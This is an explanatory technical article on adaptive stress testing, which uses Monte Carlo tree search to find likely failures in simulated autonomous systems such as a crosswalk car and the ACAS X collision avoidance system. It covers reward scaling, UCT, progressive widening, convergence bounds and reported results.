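# Monte Carlo tree search for finding failures in simulated autonomous systems, and how rollout policies and value networks guide it

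## What does it mean to search a simulator for failures?

Engineers test aircraft collision avoidance systems, self-driving software and ship autopilots in simulation because real accidents kill people and the accidents that matter are too rare to wait for. A simulator also lets the tester control disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and the movements of other road users. Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a framework for choosing these disturbances by search. A program chooses them one time step at a time and receives a score based on how close the simulation came to an accident and how plausible the disturbances were. It then uses the scores from earlier simulations to guide its choices in later ones. The first solver for AST was Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of choices from repeated simulations and favors branches that scored well or that it has seldom tried.

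The framework dates from 2015, when Ritchie Lee and four co-authors used it to test a prototype of ACAS X, the collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing for airliners. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives a fuller account, on which most later work builds. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) still starts from almost the same objective and reward to search for ship collisions, but it uses a recurrent neural network instead of a tree.

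### A car at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the framework to cars with a deliberately simple example. A car drives towards a crosswalk on an otherwise empty street while a pedestrian sets out to cross. In the version in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020), the car starts 35 m from the crosswalk at 11.2 m/s (about 25 miles per hour) and the pedestrian starts 2 m away, walking at 1 m/s. Without braking, the car would reach the crosswalk in just over three seconds.

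The system under test is the driving software, here a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, modified so that the nearest pedestrian in the road takes the place of that vehicle. The tester runs the software as a black box. It takes in sensor readings and outputs an acceleration, and the search does not use anything that happens in between.

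A disturbance is anything in the simulated surroundings that the search can set at a time step. At the crosswalk, the search sets six numbers for each pedestrian: two components of acceleration and four errors that the simulator adds to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The disturbance model gives the probability of each value in normal operation. Koren and colleagues chose a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero, so on average the pedestrian stays on course and the sensors are accurate, but a hard swerve is still possible, though unlikely.

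The failure event is a collision. The miss distance measures how close a simulation came to one, in this case by the gap between the car and the closest pedestrian when the simulation ends. An episode is one simulation from start to finish, and a simulator step is one advance of the clock within it. Researchers in this field usually measure a search's computation in simulator steps, since running the simulator takes most of the computing time.

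The failures a search finds depend heavily on how the tester defines failure. Koren and colleagues counted every collision, and in two of their three scenarios the search returned a pedestrian who walks into the car, which gives the designer nothing to repair. The other scenario exposed a real fault in the software, which ignores people until they step into the road, so someone who comes quickly off the kerb leaves the car too little time to brake. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, had the same problem, so they counted a collision only if the car had broken a set of formal driving rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in more than a chosen fraction of the time steps. The car was blameless in the most common type of collision when all collisions counted, but in most of those found with the narrower definition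 it had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the episode.

### Why random simulation is wasteful

The obvious way to test the car is to draw disturbances at random from the disturbance model, run the simulation many times and wait for a collision. If a single run fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs contain at least one failure with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If one run in 100,000 fails, a thousand runs have about a 1% chance of including a failure. Reaching a 90% chance takes about 230,000 runs.

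Failures are rare in mature systems. Lee and colleagues cite official figures for ACAS X in which about one simulated encounter in 5,700 ended in a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A tester drawing such encounters at random would need about 13,000 for a 90% chance of seeing at least one near collision. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,000 random simulations of the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck, which took 26 hours and 14 minutes and produced no collision. Zero collisions in 2,000 runs is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a collision rate as high as one in 670. At the same pace, 230,000 runs would take about four months.

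Random simulation wastes effort because no run profits from the ones before it. An episode in which the car stops a metre short of the pedestrian counts exactly as much as one in which the two never come near each other. A guided search uses the miss distance to tell them apart and spends its next simulations near the closer call. On the same truck, after 1,000 training episodes, adaptive stress testing produced a collision in 94.6% of a further 300. (That is a search failure rate, the share of the search's own episodes that fail. It is no estimate of how often the truck would crash.)

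Formal verification, the other main alternative, involves building a mathematical model of the system and trying to prove that no failure exists. It can provide a guarantee that simulation cannot, but it scales poorly to large systems and requires knowledge of the system's internals, which a black-box tester does not have.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Write $\mathbf{x}$ for a whole sequence of disturbances and $p(\mathbf{x})$ for its probability under the disturbance model. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks. Falsification means finding any $\mathbf{x}$ that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failing $\mathbf{x}$ with the highest $p(\mathbf{x})$. Failure probability estimation asks for a single number,

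$$P_{\text{fail}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\mathbf{x}\text{ causes a failure}\}\big],$$

the expected share of failures when disturbances come from the model.

Falsification only requires finding a failure, even one where a pedestrian sprints into the side of a stationary car. Lee and colleagues search for the most likely failure because it is so easy to find just any failure. For example, an oncoming driver can always swerve across at the last moment, and no software in the other car can prevent the crash. Ranking failures by probability puts such cases below those that might plausibly happen.

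Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer point out that the probability of the most likely failure is also an upper bound on the probability of every other failing path. The bound applies to individual paths, not to their total probability. If a thousand distinct failing paths each have a probability of one in ten million, the total is one in ten thousand, a thousand times the bound. Estimating that total requires other methods.

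Some researchers prefer to start by estimating the total probability of failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that this estimate also yields the other two results, since building it requires finding failures, and the most likely one can then be picked from the estimated distribution. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that searches for a single worst or most likely failure tend to converge on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Both points are fair, but a tester who needs only one credible failure to show the designers does not have to map all of them.

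### The search as a decision problem

AST treats the search as a Markov decision process, in which an agent observes a state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and the action. The agent is the adversary that controls the car's surroundings, and its actions are the disturbances. The car and all its software are part of the world that reacts to them. The agent looks for the disturbances that maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

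Strictly, the agent should see the simulator's whole state, but often it cannot. Lee and colleagues, for example, received ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal memory they could not read. They used the list of disturbances so far in place of the state. This works because the disturbances account for all the randomness in the simulation, so replaying the same ones from the same start always leads to the same state.

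With $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ for the probability of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$, and $E$ for the set of failure states, the AST objective is

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{t_{\text{end}}-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{t_{\text{end}}-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{t_{\text{end}}}\in E .$$

In words: among all the paths that end in failure, find the one whose disturbances are jointly the most probable.

A learning algorithm cannot use a constraint directly, so Lee and colleagues turned the objective into a reward with three parts:

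$$R(s,x)=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the episode ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a failure bonus of zero or more and $d$ is the miss distance. The reward uses the logarithm of each step's probability because adding these logarithms gives the logarithm of the whole path's probability. Lee and colleagues do not discount later rewards, because a discount would make late disturbances count for less than early ones and the sum would no longer match the probability of the path.

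### Getting the scales right

The agent adds the three parts of the reward even though they have different units. One is an arbitrary bonus, one a length and one a log-probability. One of the near mid-air collisions that Lee and colleagues found had a probability density of $5.3\times10^{-18}$, a log-likelihood of about −40. Adding the parts can go wrong when the agent compares a failing path with that log-likelihood to an uneventful one that has a log-likelihood of −5 and misses by 20 m.

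| Terminal reward | Failing path | Path that misses by 20 m | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, distance in metres | −40 | −25 | the miss |
| No bonus, distance in feet | −40 | −70.6 | the failure |
| Bonus of 100, distance in metres | 60 | −25 | the failure |
| No bonus, penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 per metre | −40 | −30,005 | the failure |

The definition permits a zero bonus, but a perfect optimiser would then return the harmless path, and measuring miss distance in feet instead of metres would make it return the failing one. A failing path scores higher than a harmless one only if the bonus exceeds the harmless path's log-likelihood, minus its miss distance, minus the failing path's log-likelihood. For the pair in the table, that threshold is 15. If the harmless path missed by one metre instead of 20, the threshold would be 34. The miss-distance penalty is therefore weakest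 for near misses, which the search tends towards, so something else has to separate a near miss from a hit.

In the aircraft work, the definition of failure may have provided part of that separation. Two aircraft that avoid a near mid-air collision are at least 100 feet apart, so if the distance is in feet, every miss receives a penalty of at least 100. The crosswalk problem has no such margin, and Koren and colleagues added one with the penalty in the last row of the table. A fixed penalty for every miss has the same effect as an equal bonus for every failure, because adding a constant to every episode's total leaves the order of the episodes unchanged.

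Lee and colleagues warn that the gap between $R_E$ and $-d$ must be "sufficiently large", but their derivation makes the requirement look milder than it is. They write the return as the sum of the log-likelihoods plus the terminal reward, then in the last line replace the sum of logarithms with the product of the probabilities, citing the convexity of the logarithm. The logarithm is concave. It is also always increasing, which would preserve the order of paths if it applied to the whole expression, but the terminal reward is outside it. The substitution reverses the ranking in the first row of the table. With the product, the failing path scores practically zero and the miss about −20, so the failing path ranks higher, but under the actual reward it scores 15 lower than the miss.

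The reward still ranks failing paths by probability. They all receive the same bonus and no distance penalty, so their returns differ only in their summed log probabilities. If the reward terms are scaled so that the best failing path scores above every path that doesn't fail, the path with the highest return is the most probable failure, the one the search is meant to find.

When disturbances are continuous, $p$ is a probability density, so its value depends on the units. Changing the unit of acceleration adds the same constant to the log-likelihood of every step. This can reverse the ranking of a collision after 20 steps and another after 50, and the objective as written doesn't determine which order is right.

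In practice a tester does not know the log-likelihoods in advance, so they pick large constants to be safe. Warner and colleagues measured the effect of this choice on their truck, training for 300 episodes at each setting. When they raised the fixed penalty for an episode without a collision from 500 to 10,000, the search failure rate rose from 45% to 96%, but the failures were less likely ones, with the average log-likelihood falling from −2,465 to −5,360. The rate did not rise steadily, since a penalty of 1,000 gave 72% and one of 5,000 only 55%. The weight on distance mattered much less, with the rate staying between 93% and 98% as the weight grew from 100 to 5,000. In theory, once the penalty is large enough, raising it further cannot change which failing path ranks first. I suspect the results differ from the theory because 300 episodes is too short a search for it to apply, and the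 learner settles for collisions it can reach. Warner and colleagues used soft actor-critic, a method that trains neural networks, so the figures do not carry over directly to tree search.

The likelihood term can also skew the search. For the crosswalk problem, Koren and colleagues replaced the log-likelihood with $-\log(1+M)$, where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, roughly the number of standard deviations between a disturbance and its mean. Under a Gaussian model, the true log-likelihood falls with $M^2/2$ instead. One disturbance of three standard deviations followed by eight undisturbed steps is then as likely as nine steps of one standard deviation each, but the substitute subtracts 1.4 for the first sequence and 6.2 for the second. A search with this reward therefore favours a single violent disturbance over a run of small ones, even when both paths end in failure and the original reward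 would have ranked them equally.

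## How does tree search decide which simulation to run next?

The reward scores completed episodes. To choose the next episode, a search also has to score the ways an episode can begin, for example whether having a pedestrian speed up in the first time step is a better start than having the pedestrian slow down. MCTS gets these scores from a tree of the beginnings it has already tried.

The root of the tree represents the initial state. Each branch is a disturbance, and the node at its end is the state that follows. For every branch $x$ leaving a node $s$, the program stores a visit count $N(s,x)$ and a mean return $Q(s,x)$, which is the average total reward that past episodes collected from that branch to the end of the episode. It also stores the number of visits $N(s)$ to the node.

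### One iteration

Each iteration runs one episode. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) divides each iteration into selection, expansion, simulation (the rollout) and backup.

During selection, the program starts at the root, picks a stored branch, and advances the simulator one step using the disturbance stored on that branch. It repeats this at each existing node it reaches. When it reaches a state that has no node, it adds one, a step called expansion. Each iteration adds at most one node.

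A rollout policy selects the disturbances from the new node to the end of the episode. Lee and colleagues sample these disturbances at random from the disturbance model, so the rest of the episode is an ordinary random simulation.

In the backup the program goes back over the branches it selected and updates their means. If the episode collected a return of $q$ from a branch onwards, and the count already includes this visit, the update is

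$$Q(s,x)\leftarrow Q(s,x)+\frac{q-Q(s,x)}{N(s,x)} .$$

A branch with a mean return of −55 after five visits rises to −50 when the sixth visit returns −25. The search does not add the rollout's disturbances to the tree, so they influence later choices only through the means of the branches above them.

### The selection rule

Most programs select branches by a rule called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006. At node $s$ it takes the branch with the highest value of

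$$Q(s,x)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}} .$$

The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second is an exploration bonus weighted by the constant $c$. The bonus halves when a branch's own visit count quadruples, and it grows slowly while the search visits other branches, because $N(s)$ keeps rising. The rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while losing as little as possible on the others.

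Lee and colleagues label each branch with a seed, an integer that fixes the simulator's random number generator and so determines which disturbance the simulator draws. Suppose a node has three seeds that have been visited 16 times in total.

| Seed | Visits | Mean return | Square-root factor | Score if c = 100 | Score if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −40 | 0.53 | 12.7 | −34.7 |
| B | 5 | −55 | 0.74 | 19.5 | −47.6 |
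| C | 1 | −70 | 1.67 | 96.5 | −53.3 |

With $c=100$, the search runs C next, although C's only result so far is the worst of the three. This is sensible because one random rollout is weak evidence about a seed. If C kept returning −70, the search would run it three more times before running B. With $c=10$, the search runs A next instead. The choice switches from A to C at about $c=26$.

### Why c must match the reward

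The square root has no units, so $c$ has the units of the reward. If a tester multiplies every reward by ten, $c$ must also be multiplied by ten to keep the choices the same. Asai and Wissow (2024) point out in *Extreme Value Monte Carlo Tree Search for Classical Planning* that $c$ originally stood for the upper limit of a known reward range in UCB1, the bandit rule from which UCT takes its bonus. In practice, people tune it. Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Task Shielding*, give $\sqrt2$ as the typical value when returns lie between 0 and 1. By that scaling, the $c=100$ that Lee and colleagues used for their aircraft suits returns that span about 71 units.

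Returns in AST have no such fixed range. Two failing paths may differ by ten or twenty units of log-likelihood, while two paths without a failure may differ by thousands. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) sets the penalty for an episode without a collision at 100,000, plus 10,000 for every metre between car and pedestrian. If $c$ were 100, a branch visited once, at a node visited 2,000 times, would have a bonus of 276. That would offset less than three centimetres of distance, so the search would stay with whichever branch happened to come closest to a collision early on.

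Raising $c$ to 100,000 would restore exploration among the misses but spoil the comparison of failures. At the same node, a branch with 10 visits would get a bonus about 4,000 points higher than one with 11, far more than any plausible difference in log-likelihood. With penalties on this scale, no single value of $c$ works well both for finding a failure and for then finding a more likely one.

One way out is to let the search measure the scale itself. Asai and Wissow work on classical planning, where a program looks for a sequence of deterministic actions that reaches a goal. They tested several selection rules on 772 planning problems, with a limit of 10,000 evaluated states for each. Tree search with UCB1 solved 412 of them. With a rule that replaces $c$ by the standard deviation of the values seen under each branch, it solved 583. (That rule also drops the division by the visit count,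 so the scale may not account for the whole gain.)

### Progressive widening

UCT divides by a branch's visit count, so a branch with no visits gets an infinite score. The search must therefore try every branch at a node once before it repeats any. In chess, this takes only a few dozen iterations per node, one for each legal move. A 32-bit seed has more than four billion values, so each of 2,000 iterations would try a new seed at the root, and the search would amount to random simulation with the added work of maintaining a tree.

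Progressive widening prevents this by limiting the number of children. A node may gain a new branch only while its number of branches is below

$$k\,N(s)^{\alpha},$$

with $k$ and $\alpha$ chosen by the tester and $\alpha$ less than one. Otherwise the search has to choose among the branches it already has. Lee and colleagues set $k=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.85$ and ran 2,000 iterations for each aircraft encounter. Under these settings a node gets new seeds on its 1st, 3rd, 6th and 9th visits. By the 2,000th visit it is gaining about one in every seven. The limit then stands at

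$$0.5\times 2000^{0.85}\approx 320$$

seeds at the root, or about six visits each. With $\alpha=0.5$ it would be 23 seeds, with some 87 visits each.

Six visits produce only a small tree. The first creates the node at the end of the branch, the other five are split between two seeds below it, and the branch usually ends three or four steps from the root. UCT sends more visits to promising seeds, but those seeds also gain continuations faster. A seed with 100 visits can have 25 continuations, which again leaves about four visits for each. The aircraft episodes ran for up to 50 steps, so in a typical full-length episode the tree determined the first few disturbances and the rollout policy drew the rest, more than 45.

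The wide root also makes some simulations equivalent to random testing without any search. When the search adds a new seed at the root, the tree has no nodes below that seed, so the rollout starts immediately and draws every disturbance in the episode at random. With these settings, this happens in about 320 of the 2,000 iterations, or nearly one in six.

Koren and Kochenderfer used a variant called double progressive widening, which also limits how many successor states may follow the same disturbance. The second limit matters when one disturbance can lead to several outcomes. A seed leads to only one, and Lee and colleagues left that limit out.

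### Searching a simulator that hides its state

Lee and colleagues call their version Monte Carlo tree search for seed-action simulators, or MCTS-SA. It suits simulators that don't expose their state, such as the one used with ACAS X, and needs only three operations: return to the initial state, advance one step with a given seed, and report whether the episode is over. After each step, the simulator also returns the probability of the disturbance, the miss distance, and whether a failure occurred.

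Each node stores the list of seeds that leads to it. The program cannot save the simulator's state halfway through an episode and reload it later, so to revisit a node it resets the simulator and feeds in the same seeds. If any component used randomness that the seeds didn't control, the same list would lead to different states.

Replaying an episode from the start to reach a node in the tree adds few simulator steps. Each iteration runs one episode: selection steps the simulator down the tree, and the rollout completes the episode. At up to 50 steps per episode, 2,000 iterations therefore need at most 100,000 simulator steps. If the program could load saved states, it would skip only the steps inside the tree, which make up 8% of a 50-step episode when the tree is four levels deep.

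Seeds also restrict what the search can try. Seeds 41 and 42 produce unrelated disturbances, so the program cannot make a promising gust of wind slightly stronger. It can only repeat that gust or draw another. Because the program picks seeds uniformly, the disturbances follow the disturbance model, in which extreme values are rare. A Gaussian variable falls three or more standard deviations from its mean about once in 370 draws, so 320 root seeds have a 58% chance of including at least one such value. If a failure requires several extreme disturbances in a row, the search must draw each of them by chance.

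The search probably finds its best path during a rollout, since rollouts supply most of each path, but the tree doesn't store rollouts. MCTS-SA therefore separately records the highest return so far and the full list of seeds that produced it. At the end it outputs this list, which a developer can replay to watch the episode. The best-scoring path may not end in a failure, so the tester still has to check whether it does.

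### Mean or maximum

MCTS-SA thus ranks branches by their average return but delivers the single best path, and the branch with the highest average may not contain that path. Suppose one seed has led to five misses with a return of −60 each and one failure with a return of 60, while another has led to six near misses at −30 each. The first seed's mean is −40 and the second's is −30. Both have been visited six times, so their exploration bonuses are equal, and UCT selects the second seed even though only the first has produced a failure.

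Averages make sense in backgammon. A player cannot choose the dice, so a move that turns out brilliantly one time in six and badly otherwise is usually a bad move. In AST the search controls all the dice. A path that worked once will work again on replay, and the true worth of a seed is what its best continuation achieves:

$$Q^*(s,x)=r(s,x)+\max_{x'}Q^*(s',x'),$$

where $r(s,x)$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ the next state. The mean approaches this value only if later visits concentrate on the best continuation, which six visits leave little room for. The obvious alternative is to back up the maximum. Dam, Klink and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, cite earlier results that, with enough samples, the maximum gives more accurate node values than the average.

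The case for ranking by the maximum is weaker with few samples. The maximum of 50 random rollouts is usually higher than the maximum of five, even if both branches are equally good, so the search favours branches it has already visited often. The maximum also ignores how common failures are under a branch. A seed with failures in half its rollouts is probably a better place to look for a more likely failure than a seed with only one, but only the mean distinguishes the two.

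Asai and Wissow compared the two backups directly. The comparison is relevant to AST because in their planning problems, as in AST, the search controls every action and each action has one outcome. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 772, averaged over five runs using their main measure of distance to the goal.

| Selection rule | Mean backup | Best-value backup |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 (fixed c) | 412.0 | 459.4 |
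| UCB1-Normal (bonus scaled by spread) | 283.4 | 318.8 |
| UCB1-Normal2 (bonus scaled by spread, no division by visits) | 583.0 | 567.2 |
| UCB1-Uniform (bonus scaled by range) | – | 606.4 |

Backing up the best value helped the two weaker rules and hurt UCB1-Normal2. Asai and Wissow attribute this to a mismatch between backing up the best value and the first three rules, which are all based on the statistics of averages. They designed UCB1-Uniform to use the smallest and largest values under a branch, and it did best. In a second test, with a faster implementation and a five-minute limit, it no longer solved the most problems (80.0, against 81.6 for UCB1-Normal2 with the mean), although it tended to solve them sooner.

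They also tried three bandit rules meant to find the best single reward, which seems to fit the goal of stress testing. These solved between 162 and 268 problems. UCT is the closest of the tested rules to the one Lee and colleagues used, so the first row of the table gives some reason to try the maximum in AST. This evidence is indirect, though, because the planners scored each new state with a formula instead of running random rollouts.

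A compromise is to back up something between the two. Dam and colleagues use the power mean, which for branches with equal visits is

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The power mean equals the average when $p=1$ and approaches the maximum as $p$ grows. It needs non-negative numbers, and AST returns are mostly negative, so a tester would have to add a constant first. The choice of constant can change which seed ranks higher. In the example above, adding 60 to every return, taking the power mean with $p=2$ and subtracting 60 again gives the seed with the failure a score of −11, ahead of its rival's −30. Using 1,000 instead of 60 gives it −39, which puts it behind its rival.

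The entropic risk measure avoids this problem. It averages $e^{\beta q}$, takes the logarithm and divides by $\beta$, so adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the result. For positive $\beta$, it also moves from the mean towards the maximum as $\beta$ grows. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proves convergence for a tree search built on this measure. But the measure does not scale in proportion to the returns, so $\beta$, like $c$, has to be chosen to suit the units of the reward.

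### What the convergence proofs promise

Kocsis and Szepesvári argued in 2006 that UCT's choice at the root becomes optimal as the number of simulations approaches infinity. Lee and colleagues cite a similar result for progressive widening. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, showed that the 2006 proof has a gap. The logarithm in the bonus comes from bandit problems with independent rewards drawn from a fixed distribution. Inside a tree, the returns that reach a node depend on choices further down, and those choices change as the search progresses. The proof required the average returns to concentrate around their limits exponentially fast, which is unlikely to happen inside a tree.

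Shah and colleagues repaired the result by changing the algorithm. Their bonus is proportional to $N(s)^{1/4}/N(s,x)^{1/2}$, which grows faster than the logarithmic one as visits to the node accumulate. For a tree of fixed depth $H$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, they proved that after $n$ simulations the estimate $\hat V_n$ of the root's value $V^*$ satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\hat V_n]-V^*\big|\le \gamma^{H}\varepsilon_0+O(n^{-1/2}),$$

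where $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest error in the values assigned at the bottom of the tree. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, extended the analysis to actions with random outcomes. The 2006 claim also survives in its original form. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, cite it as holding "under mild assumptions".

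AST meets one of the conditions of Shah and colleagues, since a seed has only one outcome, but it fits the others badly. They assume a fixed, finite set of actions, but progressive widening keeps adding seeds. They also assume bounded rewards, and the log-likelihood of a Gaussian disturbance has no lower limit. Finally, they need $\gamma$ below one, but Lee and colleagues do not discount, and without a discount the first term of the bound does not shrink with depth. If the tree stops after four steps and random rollouts supply the values below, running more simulations does not reduce the part of the bound that comes from rollout error.

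Even where the conditions hold, the constants are large. For a single node with $K$ branches and returns between −1 and 1, the bound that Shah and colleagues give on the error after $n$ visits is never smaller than

$$\frac{2(K-1)}{\sqrt n}\left(\frac{2}{\Delta}\right)^{2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best branch and the second best. With 320 branches, 2,000 visits and the largest possible gap of 2, this comes to about 14, although no estimate on that scale can be wrong by more than 2. The bound starts to exclude anything only after about 100,000 visits. For a gap of 0.2, that takes a billion. Cömer and colleagues note that a user who can estimate the gap can work out how many simulations are enough, but a tester who knew the gap would already know a good deal about where the failures are.

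These are upper bounds, so a search may do far better than they guarantee, but it may also do extremely badly. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives an example in which the search moves along a chain of $D$ steps and can stop at any of them. Stopping at once earns $1-1/D$, each later stop earns $1/D$ less than the one before, and only a run of $D$ continuations earns the full reward of 1. Until the search completes that run, the rewards it sees favor stopping at once. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected the 2007 proof and derived a minimum number of simulations for a bonus of the same form as the one Shah and colleagues recommend.

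They put the minimum number of simulations at more than $10^{100}$ for a chain of 25 steps, but they seem to have used a natural logarithm where their formula has a base-2 logarithm. With base 2, the formula gives only 65,536 for 25 steps. It passes $10^{100}$ at 31 steps, where trying every path would take about two billion simulations. For 50 steps, the length of the aircraft episodes, the minimum has more than ten million digits. The original UCT bonus does even worse on long chains.

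Coquelin and Munos designed the chain as a worst case for UCT, and their result does not cover programs that never revisit a finished path. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues that such worst-case results do not explain why UCT plays Go well with a limited number of iterations. Stress testing can still resemble the chain, as when a pedestrian must move away from the car before a collision becomes possible.

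Convergence is a weak guarantee for a program that records the best path it has found. There are finitely many seeds, so random simulation would also eventually draw the best sequence and record it. MCTS-SA gets this guarantee from the fully random episodes it runs whenever it adds a seed at the root. Only experiments can show whether the tree finds better failures than random simulation within a few thousand runs.

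## What has tree search found, and how does it compare with other methods?

The most detailed results for tree search with plain random rollouts come from ACAS X. Lee and colleagues reported them to the team developing the system.

### The aircraft simulator

ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and, roughly 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tells the pilot what to do, such as climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The version under test gave only vertical instructions. When several aircraft carry the system, they exchange messages so that they do not climb or descend into each other.

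Lee and colleagues put a copy of the prototype in every simulated aircraft. For encounters between two aircraft, they drew the starting positions, speeds and headings from a statistical model of US air traffic built from radar data, and kept them fixed throughout each search. The simulated sensors made no errors. The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one.

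The search otherwise controlled how the pilots flew. At every one-second step, the seed determined each aircraft's acceleration, vertical rate and turn rate. Once a pilot began to follow an instruction, the search no longer controlled the vertical rate but still controlled the other two. It could therefore find only failures in which the aircraft manoeuvre at a bad moment or unusually hard, not those caused by a faulty sensor or by a pilot who ignores an instruction altogether.

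### Near collisions between two and three aircraft

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, running 2,000 episodes for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In the other 82, a near mid-air collision may be unreachable, or the search may have missed it.

They then sorted the failures by hand and found that most had more than one cause. Several depended on the pilot's delay in responding. In one of them, ACAS X instructed a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot reacted, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft from below. ACAS X later reversed the instruction, but the pilot's delay again left too little time, and the near collision came 36 seconds into the encounter. Other failures involved very sharp turns, pilots who flew against the instruction during the delay, or an aircraft in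 level flight that suddenly accelerated vertically towards another as they were about to pass.

Lee and colleagues think the sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their likelihoods imply. The real system warns pilots about nearby traffic well before it gives an instruction, and a pilot who has just been warned is less likely to swerve into the other aircraft. Their simulator left this effect out. The ranking of failures depends on the accuracy of the disturbance model, which here made some failures look too likely. The developers also had a reason not to fix such cases, because intervening earlier would cause more unnecessary alerts.

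For encounters between three aircraft, Lee and colleagues instead placed the aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all heading for the centre, where they would meet after about 40 seconds without intervention. The search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, with only 1,000 episodes per encounter. The higher rate is weak evidence that a third aircraft makes encounters more dangerous, because all three started on course for the same point.

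The three-aircraft searches also exposed a design fault. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, using messages that determine which one climbs and which descends. When three aircraft meet, one may receive conflicting messages from the other two. It normally stays level while they pass above and below it. In the failures, all three received conflicting messages and ACAS X gave them the same vertical rate to follow, so they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation.

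The ACAS X team already knew about this problem, and engineers were working on it for both ACAS X and its predecessor. The search found a fault the experts took seriously without access to the program's internals, which is a good sign, though a fault they didn't know about would have been stronger evidence.

### Searching for failures that only one system has

Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with the system it was to replace, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). They wanted encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. Their method, differential adaptive stress testing, runs two simulators side by side, one with each system, and feeds both the same seed at every step. Write $T_i$ for the terminal reward of simulator $i$, which is $R_E$ after a near collision and $-d_i$ otherwise. The return of a path is then

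$$G=T_1-T_2+\sum_t\big(\log p^{(1)}_t+\log p^{(2)}_t\big),$$

where simulator 1 contains the system under test and simulator 2 the baseline. MCTS-SA needs no changes, because the pair of simulators still takes one seed per step and returns one reward.

The shared seeds produce the same disturbances only while the two systems behave alike. Once the systems give different instructions, the simulators are in different states, and the same seed can make a pilot turn left in one and right in the other. A failure that appears in only one simulator may therefore be partly caused by different disturbances as well as by the different instructions.

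The return also increases when the baseline's aircraft stay farther apart. With no failure bonus and equal likelihoods, a path with a near collision under ACAS X and a miss of 600 feet under TCAS scores 600. A path with misses of 200 feet under ACAS X and 1,000 feet under TCAS scores 800, although neither system failed. The bonus has to be large enough to outweigh such differences, as it does in ordinary stress testing.

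For this comparison, Lee and colleagues used a later ACAS X prototype. They searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters with 3,000 episodes each and kept the ten best paths from every search, 27,000 in all. Near collisions occurred in 28 of these paths, which came from 10 starting positions. When they swapped the roles and looked for failures of TCAS, they found 39 such paths from 22 starting positions.

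The starting positions are a better basis for comparison than the paths, since ten paths from one search may be variations on the same failure. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about one time in 20. Random simulation gives much firmer evidence about which system is safer. In official tests on three sets of between 100,000 and 75 million encounters, ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near collisions than TCAS. The search results also favor ACAS X, but they are mainly useful as examples of how the systems fail.

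ACAS X alerts later than TCAS. This avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. In one failure, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second and could not level off in time. In the same encounter, TCAS prevented the near collision by instructing both pilots earlier.

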